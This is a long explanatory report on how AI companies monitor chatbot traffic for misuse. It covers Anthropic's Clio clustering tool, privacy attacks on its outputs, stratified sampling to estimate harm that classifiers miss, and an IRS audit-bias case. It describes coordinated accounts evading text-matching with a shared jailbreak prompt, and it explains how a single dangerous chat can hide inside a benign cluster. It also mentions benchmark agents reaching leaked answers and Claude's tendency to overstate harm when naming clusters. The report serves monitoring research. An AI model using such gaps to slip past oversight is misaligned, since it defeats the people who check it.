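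In both tests, the researchers gave Clio the list of broad topics, so the 94% measures how well it sorts chats into known topics, not how well it finds unexpected ones. When Clio created its own topics, most of the results looked sensible, but the researchers did not calculate an accuracy score.

Accuracy on the ordinary topics varied little across 15 languages, from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. The paper doesn't report accuracy by language for the harmful topics, where a weakness in one language would matter more to a safety team.

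Topics also differed by language in Clio's analysis of 2.3 million real conversations. Economic theory, care for ageing populations, and anime and manga were more common outside English, and elder care was especially common in Japanese and Chinese. The researchers sampled by reply, which gives long conversations more weight, so some of the differences could reflect how long people chat about a topic. A safety team could use the same comparison to look for abuse concentrated in one language.

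### Finding missed harm and false alarms

Anthropic can also use the groups to check its safety classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on 500,000 random conversations and compared each group's average concern score with the share of its conversations the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so the scores and flags broadly agreed, but each accounts for only about half of the variation in the other. The groups where the two measures disagree are the most useful to read.

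| Average concern score | Classifier flag rate | Example from the paper | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | "Ethically unconstrained" role-play | The chats are probably harmful |
| High | Low | Requests for explicit content | The classifiers are missing harm |
| Low | High | Choosing profile pictures and headshots | The classifiers are raising false alarms |
| Low | Low | Legal discussions | The chats are probably harmless |

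The classifiers often missed sexually explicit material when users asked Claude to translate it. They also flagged only 60% of conversations in a group asking for an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence. Their false alarms included programming questions about security, conversations about the combat statistics of creatures in the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons, and requests for help with résumés, probably because résumés are full of personal information.

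For this comparison, the researchers treated the concern score as the correct answer, but it is a model's judgment. Its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.84 on the 200 conversations they checked by hand. The safety software had already flagged half of those, so they varied much more in how worrying they were than ordinary traffic does, and agreement on ordinary traffic would probably be lower. If Claude and the classifiers both miss the same kind of harm, a harmful group will look harmless on both measures.

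### Abuse spread across many accounts

The best evidence for grouping chats is that it has exposed abuse that no single chat would reveal. Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No conversation broke Anthropic's rules on its own, so even a perfect classifier of single chats would have missed the abuse. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were being used together to produce spam, and removed them.

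In another case, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt to get Claude to engage in sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic doesn't usually remove an account for one such violation, but it removed these because they were coordinated. Clio also led staff to accounts reselling access to Claude. Several of these schemes varied their wording enough to evade a search for matching text, but Clio could still detect them because it groups chats by meaning. The paper doesn't report how many suspicious groups turned out to be innocent, so readers can't calculate the method's precision.

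Anthropic also runs Clio when it is unsure what to look for. It did this after its October 2024 release of a model that could operate a computer, and before that year's US elections. The groups of election-related chats were mostly harmless, such as explanations of the political system. Staff looked more closely at some others, often by running Clio again on a narrower set and sometimes by reading chats. Most of the election-related activity they removed was ordinary campaigning that Anthropic's rules prohibited, such as writing campaign material.

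Anthropic's misuse investigators have since used Clio together with classifiers and hierarchical summarization (summarizing chats, then summarizing the summaries) to find cases that the company's standard detection missed.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002% contained requests that broke Anthropic's election rules. If the second figure is a share of the whole sample, it represents only about five conversations. With so small a count, the expected number in such a sample could plausibly be anywhere from about two to twelve, even if the model made no mistakes.

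### When staff can open individual accounts

Anthropic uses Clio differently for research and for safety, and drops two of its main privacy protections in safety runs.

| | Research run | Safety run |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum group size | Yes | No |
| Final privacy check | Yes | No |
| Results linked to accounts | No | Yes |
| Who can see the results | Anthropic's analysts, and sometimes outside researchers or the public | A small number of authorised staff |

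According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, staff cannot read the underlying chats in research runs. If a research run reveals violations, Anthropic passes the group-level results, but not the conversations, to its Safeguards team.

In safety runs, Anthropic can trace a suspicious group of chats to individual accounts. Designated members of the Trust and Safety team may read conversations flagged for breaking the usage policy, but only in a secure environment and for a legitimate safety purpose. Some customers are exempt, including trusted organisations whose agreements bar Anthropic from retaining their data.

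Tamkin and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Anthropic did not automatically ban or restrict accounts based on Clio's groups. This matters because if 3% of the conversations in a group of 1,000 don't clearly belong there, banning everyone in the group could punish about 30 users for something they didn't do. Anthropic has not disclosed how many chats its staff typically read before they act against a group, or how many of those chats prove harmless.

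### How a dangerous chat can disappear into a group

In research runs, Clio discards groups that are too small, along with any dangerous chats in them. Safety runs keep small groups, but a single dangerous chat may still not get its own group. K-means assigns every chat to the nearest group, so a chat from someone planning an attack could be grouped with 999 chats from people writing violent fiction.

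There is only a 5% chance that the dangerous chat's summary would be among the 50 random summaries given to the model that names this group. Even if it were, the model is instructed to choose a name that fits most of the summaries. The dangerous chat would also barely change the group's average concern score. If it scores 5 and the others score 1, the average is 1.004.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse and can't prove that a harm is absent. They recommend using it alongside other methods. A safety team could also read the highest-scoring chats in groups with low averages, but it would then rely on classifier scores again.

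How well grouping works therefore depends on how concentrated the harm is. Suppose Clio divides the earlier example's million conversations, 1,000 of them harmful, into 1,000 equal groups. Staff pick five suspicious groups, and reviewers read 1,000 conversations chosen at random from those five. If the five groups contain 500 of the harmful conversations, the reviewers will find about 100, compared with 38 using the classifier. If they contain about 190, grouping will match the classifier. If the harmful conversations are spread evenly across all the groups, the reviewers will find about one, the same as if they had sampled all traffic at random.

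Another weakness is that Clio puts each conversation in only one group, even if it covers several topics. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic. If a user spends most of a chat fixing code and then mentions wanting to die, Clio could put the chat in a programming group.

Clio can also make harmless chats sound dangerous. In its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Anthropic explains that the instructions for naming groups favour clear descriptions of harm, and that Claude tends to err on the side of naming a problem. It can label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". If a facet requires Claude to say what went wrong in each chat and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault in every one.

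Anthropic advises researchers not to use Clio's groups to measure how common a harm is. Two runs on the same data will produce different groups, and small changes in how Claude words its summaries can split one topic into several. To measure prevalence, Anthropic recommends having a model sort chats into fixed categories, then using the groups to understand what each category contains. It also cautions that the 2024 accuracy figures apply to groups based on topic, and that the original paper did not validate facets about Claude's behaviour or the user's emotions. For a safety team looking for leads, overstated group descriptions mostly waste reviewers' time, but they also lead people to read more harmless chats.

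### Testing Clio's privacy

Tamkin and colleagues used the automated privacy check to measure how much private information remained after each step for 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations contained details that could identify a person or a small group or organisation, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions.

The automated check was 98% accurate on 1,237 test examples. The researchers made the 630 unsafe examples by adding fictional private details to safe descriptions, so this test doesn't show how well the check would work against someone deliberately trying to extract information.

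In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an outsider could learn private details from the output of a local copy of Clio. They mixed invented medical chats with 1,000 real chats from WildChat, a public dataset. Their simulated outsider could add chats to the data and read the resulting group descriptions. The outsider knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the patient's disease. When the copy ran on Claude models, the outsider succeeded in up to 39% of cases, compared with 22% by guessing without Clio's output.

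Larger samples offered more protection. In a version where the outsider knew five symptoms and answered only when confident, the share of diseases recovered fell from 26% with 1,000 chats to 2% with 100,000. But even in the largest sample, every answer the outsider gave was correct. The researchers also tested the privacy check, across four families of models, on 163 group descriptions that had revealed a disease, and it rejected none of them.

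Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and told the researchers that it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. In its August 2026 appendix, it argues that planting chats is possible but too difficult to be worthwhile. It announces the dates of a sample only after the study, and the planted chats would have to be picked in random sampling, fall into a group that meets the minimum size, and pass automated and human review.

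Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. They also criticize an audit Anthropic commissioned for not considering this threat. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from group descriptions that Anthropic was about to publish. They identified nobody but linked one group to a popular open-source project. The audit is good evidence about what an outsider can learn from the finished descriptions, but the team had no chance to influence the data beforehand. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially.

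A stronger defence is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one chat can change the published results. In the researchers' tests with Claude models, a system with a fairly weak version of this limit reduced the accuracy of the outsider's confident answers from 100% to 48%. It also made the results less useful, for instance by covering fewer topics. For a safety team, the more basic problem is that the limit would hide a single dangerous chat. The attack requires access to the group descriptions, so it mainly threatens studies that Anthropic shares or publishes, and much less the safety runs that only a few staff can see.

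### Studies by outside researchers

In 2026, Anthropic let outside researchers design studies for the first time. Teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each received results from about 250,000 conversations from April and May, but had no access to the chats themselves. Stanford and Oxford studied Claude.ai, while METR studied Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Stanford found that in more than half of conversations, people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

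Anthropic's staff reviewed every group description before sharing it. They passed on most descriptions of misuse, but withheld details of how users had got around Claude's safeguards. Anthropic told the researchers which groups it had altered or removed and why, and published the same results the teams received.

| Team | Groups altered or removed | Share of conversations in those groups |
|---|---|---|
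| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic could not veto findings for being unflattering, but it made the final decision on what data to share. Withholding instructions for evading safeguards is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't use this data to judge how often those safeguards fail, which is one of the most important things they might want to check.

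The Oxford figures exclude one facet, which Anthropic removed because it strongly suspected that a badly worded question had produced misleading descriptions. Such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the chats. The teams had tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the conversations, but people use WildChat more for casual and creative purposes, and some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic. Anthropic could test questions more realistically on a small random sample of Claude chats from users who had agreed to let researchers read them, though these users may use Claude differently from those who don't agree.

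## Stratified and weighted samples: experiments with few human labels

To learn how much harm its classifiers, user reports and topic groups have missed, a company has to read some chats that none of them flagged. It can divide the traffic into strata by classifier score, read a larger share of the chats in the riskier strata, and weight the results to correct for the imbalance. The formulas for this also show how much a sample that measures harm accurately differs from one that finds a lot of it.

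### Estimating a total from an uneven sample

Give each chat *i* a label *y*ᵢ, which is 1 if the chat is harmful and 0 if it is not. The company wants the total *T*, the sum of all the labels, but it learns a label only when someone reads the chat. If *π*ᵢ is the chat's inclusion probability, the inverse-probability estimate of the total is

*T̂* = Σ *y*ᵢ / *π*ᵢ, summed over the reviewed chats.

Chat *i* adds *y*ᵢ / *π*ᵢ to this sum when it is in the sample, which happens with probability *π*ᵢ, and otherwise adds nothing. Its average contribution is *π*ᵢ × *y*ᵢ / *π*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ, and adding these averages over all chats gives *T*. This holds however bad the classifier is, as long as the company knows every inclusion probability and none of them is zero.

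If reviewers draw *n*ₕ chats at random from the *N*ₕ chats in stratum *h*, each chat in that stratum has an inclusion probability of *n*ₕ / *N*ₕ. So we can estimate the total number of harmful chats by multiplying each stratum's size by the share of its reviewed chats that are harmful, then adding up the results.

To see how far off the estimate could be, let *p*ₕ be the true share of harmful chats in the stratum. The labels there have a standard deviation of *S*ₕ = √(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)), and the average of *n*ₕ labels has a variance of *S*ₕ² / *n*ₕ. Multiplying the average by *N*ₕ multiplies its variance by *N*ₕ². Reviewers draw from each stratum separately, so the variances add:

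Var(*T̂*) = Σ *N*ₕ² *S*ₕ² / *n*ₕ.

The standard error is the square root of this. (The formula leaves out a correction that is tiny when reviewers read only a small part of each stratum.)

With a fixed budget of *n* reviews, the company can choose the *n*ₕ that make the variance smallest. One more review in a stratum lowers the variance by about (*N*ₕ*S*ₕ / *n*ₕ)². If that gain is larger in one stratum than in another, moving a review to the first improves the estimate at no cost. The best division is therefore the one where *N*ₕ*S*ₕ / *n*ₕ is the same everywhere:

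*n*ₕ = *n* × *N*ₕ*S*ₕ / Σ *N*ₕ*S*ₕ.

This rule, called Neyman allocation, makes each stratum's sample size proportional to the stratum's size times its standard deviation. The variance is then (Σ *N*ₕ*S*ₕ)² / *n*.

### Dividing 1,000 reviews between flagged and unflagged chats

In the example of a million conversations, the classifier's flag creates two strata.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
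| Chats (*N*ₕ) | 20,780 | 979,220 |
| Harmful chats | 800 | 200 |
| Standard deviation of the labels (*S*ₕ) | 0.192 | 0.0143 |
| *N*ₕ × *S*ₕ | 3,998 | 13,993 |
| Reviews under Neyman allocation | 222 | 778 |

Labels vary about 13 times as much among flagged chats as among unflagged ones, but there are 47 times as many unflagged chats, so most of the reviews go to them. The standard error of the estimated total falls from about 1,000 with a simple random sample to about 570. A simple random sample would need roughly 3,100 reviews to reach the same standard error.

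Nearly all of that gain comes from oversampling flagged chats. If reviewers sampled the strata in their true proportions, reading 21 flagged chats and 979 unflagged ones, the standard error would be about 984.

A standard error of 570 is still large when the true total is 1,000. Reducing it to 100 would take about 29,500 reviews with Neyman allocation, which is 61 weeks of full-time work for one person at five minutes per chat. With a simple random sample, it would take about 90,800 reviews, or 189 weeks.

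The standard error also doesn't show that the estimates mostly cluster around two values. Each harmful chat found in the flagged stratum counts as about 94, while each one found in the unflagged stratum counts as about 1,259. Around 85% of samples contain no harmful unflagged chats, and their estimates centre on 800, as if the classifier had missed nothing. Most of the others contain one, and their estimates centre on about 2,060. A company that drew one of the 85% and estimated the variance from it would also assign zero variance to the unflagged stratum, and report a standard error of about 270 instead of 570.

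When a random sample of *n* chats from a stratum contains no harmful ones, a safer way to report the result is the "rule of three", which puts the stratum's harmful share below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For a sample of 778 unflagged chats, that limit corresponds to about 3,800 missed harmful conversations across the stratum.

*Beyond Simulations* (2026) applied this rule to real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Clinicians read a random 600 of 20,000 conversations without seeing the software's conclusions. They checked for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and whether the chatbot had offered crisis resources. With 600 conversations, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.5% on the share of all conversations in which the whole system missed such a risk. In the million-conversation example, that limit would still allow 5,000 missed cases, five times the number of harmful chats.

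### The conflict between finding and measuring

Reviewers find about nine harmful chats under Neyman allocation, compared with 38 when they read only flagged chats. Other ways of dividing the 1,000 reviews give totals between these two.

| Flagged chats read | Unflagged chats read | Harmful chats found | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample of all chats | | 1 | 1,000 |
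| 222 | 778 | 9 | 570 |
| 500 | 500 | 19 | 650 |
| 800 | 200 | 31 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 38 | No valid estimate of the whole total |

The even split looks like a good compromise. It finds more than twice as many harmful chats as Neyman allocation, and its standard error is only about 14% larger. The 800–200 split matches the precision of a simple random sample and finds 31 times as many harmful chats, so a simple random sample is hard to justify if the company has a classifier this good. However, 96% of samples of 200 unflagged chats would contain no harmful ones, so reviewers would learn very little from this split about what the classifier misses.

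In the last row, moving even 100 reviews to unflagged chats would give a valid but very imprecise estimate, and the company would miss only about four of the 38 harmful chats as a result.

### What finer score bands would change

A classifier usually gives a score, so a company can use more than two strata. The lower threshold considered earlier, which raised recall to 95%, separates 80,070 unflagged chats with fairly high scores from the rest. Suppose also that the 2,000 highest-scoring chats contain 500 of the 800 flagged harmful ones. Neyman allocation over these four bands would then look like this:

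| Score band | Chats | Harmful | Reviews | Harmful chats found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 2,000 | 500 | 65 | 16 |
| Other flagged chats | 18,780 | 300 | 176 | 3 |
| Just below the threshold | 80,070 | 150 | 259 | 0.5 |
| All other chats | 899,150 | 50 | 500 | 0.03 |

The standard error falls to about 420, and reviewers find about 20 harmful chats instead of nine. Most of the improvement in precision comes from dividing the unflagged chats, since that alone would lower the standard error to about 450. Dividing the flagged chats mainly helps reviewers find more harmful chats.

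With better scores, a team that only wanted to find harm would spend all 1,000 reviews on the top band and find about 250 harmful chats, more than 12 times as many as with Neyman allocation. With two strata, the ratio was about four. Better scores make it easier both to find harm and to estimate its rate, but using one sample for both jobs becomes a bigger compromise.

Half of the reviews still go to the lowest band, where only one chat in 18,000 is harmful. If reviewers found one there, it would add about 1,800 to the estimate. Using more bands also requires more guesses about how common harm is in each.

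### Weighting items within strata

Neyman allocation requires the standard deviation in each stratum, which depends on the harm rate the company is trying to estimate. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) describes the method as generally infeasible for this reason. The objection is strong for a new classifier but weaker for a company that reviews chats every week and can guess the standard deviations from last month's results.

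Their alternative, published in January, keeps each stratum's sample proportional to its size but draws unevenly within the stratum. The chance of drawing an item rises with a score, such as the classifier's uncertainty. Inverse-probability weighting, again, corrects for the uneven draw within each stratum: each error that a human finds is weighted by its chance under an even draw divided by its actual chance.

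Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested the method on six datasets, none of them chats. They repeatedly simulated small samples and estimated how often a classifier was wrong. The table shows selected results as relative efficiency, which is the average squared error of a simple random sample divided by that of the method. An efficiency of 6 means that a simple random sample would need about six times as many labels to do as well.

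| Data | Classifier's error rate | Labels | Strata only | Score weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images of handwritten digits | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer records | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit defaults | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Proprietary data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Proprietary data | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

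Stratification alone often helped little. In the million-conversation example, proportional allocation has an efficiency of only 1.03, compared with about 3.1 for Neyman allocation over two strata and about 5.6 over four bands.

Combining strata with score weights was usually best, but on another set of digits, with 80 labels, score weights alone reached 3.44 and the combination only 2.20. The proprietary data most resemble a safety team's problem because errors are rare, at about one in 230, though harm in the example is more than four times rarer.

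Sampling in rounds is another way to deal with the unknown standard deviations. Reviewers label a small first batch, and the company uses those labels to decide which chats to sample next. On the handwritten digits, a version of this reached 10.31 with 100 labels. If one in 1,000 chats is harmful, though, a first batch of 100 would probably contain no harmful unflagged chat, so the company would learn almost nothing about the stratum that causes most of the uncertainty.

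### Combining human reviews with a model's ratings

A company can also have a language model rate every chat and use human reviews to correct the model. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, May 2026) works out how many human reviews this requires. The estimate is the average of the model's ratings over all *N* items plus a correction calculated from the reviewed items. In the correction, the difference between the human's and the model's rating of each item is divided by that item's inclusion probability. A bad model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the correction removes the model's average error.

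The saving depends on *R*², the share of the variation in human ratings that the model's ratings explain. If humans rating *n*\* items would be precise enough without a model, and reviewers draw a share *π* of the items for human review, the same precision requires

1 / *n*\* = (1 / *N*) × [1 + (1 − *R*²)(1 − *π*) / *π*].

With *n*\* = 200, *R*² = 0.7 and 2,000 items rated by the model, a company would need 65 human reviews. Rating more items with the model helps less and less, because the number of human reviews can't fall below *n*\*(1 − *R*²), or 60 here.

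Kim then let the share reviewed differ between two strata, so that humans read more where the model is less reliable. This took up to 12.9% fewer human reviews than reviewing the same share everywhere when *R*² was 0.8 in one stratum and 0.1 in the other. With values of 0.6 and 0.3, the reduction was barely 2%.

In one of Kim's examples, the best division of human reviews between two strata saves only about 7% compared with reviewing the same share of each. Each stratum has 500 items, and the *R*² values are 0.8 and 0.3. The best division needs 94 reviews, while equal shares would need about 101 by Kim's formula. The example makes the gain look larger because it compares the best division with another that is precise enough but needs 195 reviews, most of them in the stratum where the model is already reliable.

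These figures were calculated from a formula, not measured on chats. In the million-conversation example, the classifier's flag explains only about 3% of the variation in whether a chat is harmful, because nearly all flags are false alarms. Using the flag to adjust an even sample would therefore reduce the number of reviews needed by at most about 3%, while using it to decide which chats to read reduces that number by two-thirds. When harm is rare, a classifier is more useful for choosing which chats people review than for replacing their judgments.

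### 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, tried a stratified design on real transcripts in July. The transcripts recorded AI agents attempting tests of coding, research and other skills, not conversations with the public. The researchers wanted to know whether language models could detect flaws in the tests, such as an answer left where the agent could find it.

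GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored every transcript from 0 to 3 for each type of flaw, and a score of 2 or more counted as a flag. The researchers aimed to have humans check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, or all of them if there were fewer. They then weighted each checked transcript by the number of transcripts in its stratum divided by the number checked.

Weighting changed some results substantially. When GPT-5.4 checked for unclear instructions about the format of answers, it flagged 14 of the 20 flawed transcripts that humans found in the sample, or 70%. After weighting, its estimated recall was 25%. The six flawed transcripts it missed came from the much larger unflagged strata, so each represented many more transcripts than a flagged one did. A safety team that calculated recall without weighting from a sample rich in flagged chats would overestimate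 it for the same reason.

The estimates were also very imprecise:

| Flaw that GPT-5.4 looked for | Transcripts scored | Checked by humans | Flawed ones found | Estimated recall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the answers | 1,081 | 333 | 62 | 70% (58–84%) |
| Unclear answer format | 895 | 163 | 20 | 25% (13–51%) |
| Answers that an agent could guess | 256 | 79 | 19 | 93% (80–100%) |
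| Faulty tools | 895 | 167 | 10 | 74% (42–100%) |

The researchers had hoped for about 100 confirmed flaws of each type, which they considered enough for a useful estimate of recall, but they found fewer. They calculated that if 10% of transcripts were flawed, they would have to check about 1,000 random transcripts to find 100 flawed ones. At the 0.1% rate in the million-conversation example, finding 100 harmful chats would require reading about 100,000. A company could find 100 harmful chats by reading about 2,600 flagged ones, but it couldn't estimate recall from those because the classifier caught all of them.

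### Keeping a random sample beside an enriched one

A company can keep two samples when one can't do both jobs. Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in October in *RealCompanion*, with 27,218 real chat messages between ten people and an AI companion, released with the users' consent. They wanted to know how often a user's message depended on something said earlier, outside the current thread, which, like harm, is rare.

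Their first sample was random and contained 1,169 usable messages, of which only 40 (3.4%) depended on the distant past. That was too few to study how well chatbots handle such messages, so the researchers had models search all the unused messages and verify the candidates. This gave them an enriched sample of 364 messages, all of which depended on the past.

They use only the random sample to estimate how common such messages are. Together, the samples contain 404 such messages out of 1,533, or 26%, nearly eight times the rate in the random sample. Inverse-probability weighting could not correct that figure, because a message entered the enriched sample only after the models had selected it. A company that draws its extra flagged chats at random can combine them with its main sample, since it knows their inclusion probabilities, but it can't do that with chats that staff collected because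 they turned out to be harmful.

In the random sample, a detector given each message and the three before it caught only six of the 40 real cases and raised 40 false alarms. The enriched sample alone could not have shown the false alarm rate, because it contained only real cases.

The 3.4% estimate has a 95% interval of 2.5–4.6%, but this treats the messages as independent. Two of the ten people wrote or received 73% of the messages, and three people had no message of this kind in either sample. The interval describes these ten relationships much better than it does companion users in general.

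Accuracy figures from enriched samples need similar care. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a language model's labels for psychological risk factors in AI conversations matched a human annotator's 92.4% of the time on a sample of 644 responses. The researchers chose the sample to include enough positive cases, and they warn that the figure doesn't describe accuracy across the whole population. If 0.1% of chats were harmful, a model that labeled every chat harmless would be 99.9% accurate without finding any of the harmful ones.

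### When the scores are wrong

Bad scores don't bias an inverse-probability estimate, but they can make it much less precise than the company believes. Suppose the company assumes that its classifier catches 99% of harmful chats, so that only eight are unflagged. Neyman allocation would then assign 588 reviews to flagged chats and 412 to unflagged ones, with an expected standard error of about 215. But if 200 harmful chats are actually unflagged, the true standard error is about 710. The company would rarely discover the mistake from the sample, because 92% of the time none of the 412 unflagged chats would be harmful.

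Weighting individual chats by score carries a greater risk, because a harmful chat with a very low score is very unlikely to be selected and counts as a very large number of chats if it is. On the breast cancer records, score weights alone did slightly worse than random sampling. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, limit this risk by drawing at least 10% of the main sample with equal probability for every chat. If reviewers read 1,000 of a million chats, each chat would then have at least a one in 10,000 chance of selection, so no harmful chat could count as more than 10,000. The variance could be at most about ten times that of an equal-probability sample analysed in the same way.

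Yue and Vance tested the method, called Threadsafe, on data that humans had already fully labelled. Most of the data was comments on news sites and forums, but one set was chatbot dialogues. Threadsafe estimates patterns, such as whether comments become more toxic deeper in a thread. Its 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, even with only 250 human labels. Coverage stayed close to 95% when Yue and Vance used deliberately misleading scores.

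A common shortcut failed badly in the same tests. It adjusts the model's scores to match human labels on average, then treats the adjusted scores as the truth. With 250 labels, its 95% intervals contained the true pattern only 21% of the time. With 8,000 labels, this fell to 5%, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong answer.

The shortcut fails because a model can make more errors in some of the groups that the company wants to compare. Claude Haiku wrongly flagged 12% of non-toxic news comments without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more uses of "you" and similar words. Deeper replies address someone more often, so toxicity rose with depth in Haiku's labels but fell slightly in the human labels. Haiku didn't have this particular bias in the chatbot dialogues, but a safety classifier could have others. For example, if it over-flags conversations in one language, adjusting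 its average score would still leave those conversations looking more dangerous than they are.

Even the chatbot dialogues are unlike ordinary traffic, because people were trying to provoke bad answers. Human raters judged 39% of the turns unsafe. In every set that Yue and Vance used, at least 7% of the items were positive, so Threadsafe's good results may not carry over to harm that occurs at a rate of one in 1,000.

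### Chats with no chance of selection

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a method for social media posts that uses a model's risk score only to set each post's chance of selection, not to determine whether the post breaks the rules. This keeps the prevalence estimate valid for all posts that could be sampled.

The Ash study included only users who had agreed to share their data, and only conversations of at least three messages. The researchers state that they can't estimate missed risk among users who did not consent. Those users might be more private because they are in more trouble, or might just dislike sharing data, and there is no way to tell which from the sample. A company with similar limits should report that its estimate covers only the chats it could sample, and give the share of traffic left out.

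Some pairs of messages can also have no chance of being selected together, even when every message has a chance of being selected. If reviewers never read two messages from the same conversation, they can estimate how many messages are harmful, but not how often a harmful reply follows a harmful request. Yue and Vance proved that no estimator can measure this kind of relationship without bias from labels on isolated items. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot makes bad conversations worse has to sample whole conversations, or replies together with the messages they answer.

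### When reviewers disagree or make mistakes

The formulas so far assume that a reviewer always gives the right label. Kim makes the same assumption but acknowledges that human ratings can be unreliable. Mohl and colleagues' reviewers often disagreed reasonably about what counted as a flaw, even with a written guide, and the researchers suspect that the reviewers missed some flaws.

When harm is rare, wrongly marking a harmless chat as harmful distorts the estimate more than missing a harmful one. In the million-conversation example, reviewers who miss 20% of harmful chats lower the estimated total from 1,000 to 800 on average. Reviewers who wrongly mark one harmless chat in 1,000 add about 1,000 to the total, doubling it. Nearly all of this error comes from the unflagged stratum, where each wrong mark adds 1,259 to the estimated total.

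With Neyman allocation, reviewers would mark only about ten of the 1,000 chats as harmful, so a second person could reread those ten in under an hour. This would remove most of the false positives but would not find any harmful chats that the first reviewers missed.

People also miss a larger share of positives when positives are rare. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied this effect on a platform where people label medical images. In their field experiment, 20% of the unlabelled images showed blasts, which are immature blood cells. The researchers put blasts in either 20% or 50% of the practice images, for which people learned the right answer. They also compared yes-or-no answers with probability estimates. They conclude that a company can reduce misses by including more positives among the practice images, asking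 for probabilities, and statistically adjusting the answers.

On a safety team, the problem would be worst for a reviewer assigned only unflagged chats, who might read thousands without seeing a harmful one. Mixing flagged and unflagged chats in one queue, with the scores hidden, would help. The team could also add chats already known to be harmful, as long as it left them out of the estimate.

Disagreement between reviewers also adds uncertainty. In Yue and Vance's simulations, using one randomly chosen rater per comment made the intervals 1.53 times as wide as using fixed labels. Taking the majority of three raters reduced this to 1.16 times. But with a fixed number of readings, a company using three raters could label only a third as many comments. Since an interval's width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comments labeled, its interval would be about 2.0 times as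 wide, compared with 1.53 for one rater. To measure prevalence, a company should therefore usually have one person read each chat and save second opinions for the chats marked harmful.

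## Unequal selection of groups: the US tax audit example

A classifier can select one group far more often than another even if it has no data on who belongs to which group. The best-documented case involves the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which audited about one in 190 tax returns for 2014. The IRS also audits some returns at random, and researchers have used those audits to work out whom it would have selected under different rules.

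### How the IRS chooses returns

Most IRS audits are operational, meant to recover unpaid tax. The IRS chooses these returns using risk scores, fixed rules and staff judgment, and keeps the details secret so taxpayers can't manipulate their chances of being audited. A much smaller number are research audits. For these, the National Research Program has drawn a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, which auditors check almost line by line. The IRS uses the results to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay.

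The IRS also uses the research audits to train a risk model called the Discriminant Function. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the IRS doesn't train this model on operational audits. The model therefore learns from all kinds of returns, including those that nobody found suspicious.

The IRS has a separate program, the Dependent Database, for the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). This credit supports low- and middle-income workers and can pay them more than they owe in tax. The program applies rules and risk scores to records such as birth certificates and custody decisions, then selects returns for audit without a person looking at them first.

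### Measuring a racial gap without data on race

The IRS doesn't collect data on race, so *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) infers it for 148 million returns. The researchers combined each filer's first name, surname and neighbourhood with public data on race to calculate *b*ᵢ, the probability that the filer of return *i* was Black. The calculation assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which is unlikely to be true. But the probabilities were reasonably accurate when the researchers compared them with self-reported race in North Carolina voter records for about 2.5 million matched taxpayers.

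They then estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways. If *Y*ᵢ is 1 when the IRS audited return *i* and 0 when it did not, the first estimate is

*D*ₚ = Σ *b*ᵢ*Y*ᵢ / Σ *b*ᵢ − Σ (1 − *b*ᵢ)*Y*ᵢ / Σ (1 − *b*ᵢ).

In the first estimate of the gap, a filer with a 70% probability of being Black (*b*ᵢ = 0.7) counts as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. This estimate is too low if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than non-Black taxpayers with the same *b*ᵢ. The second estimate is the slope of a straight line fitted to audits against *b*ᵢ. It is too high if, among people of the same race, those with a higher *b*ᵢ face more audits, for example because they live in poorer areas. The North Carolina records showed both patterns, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

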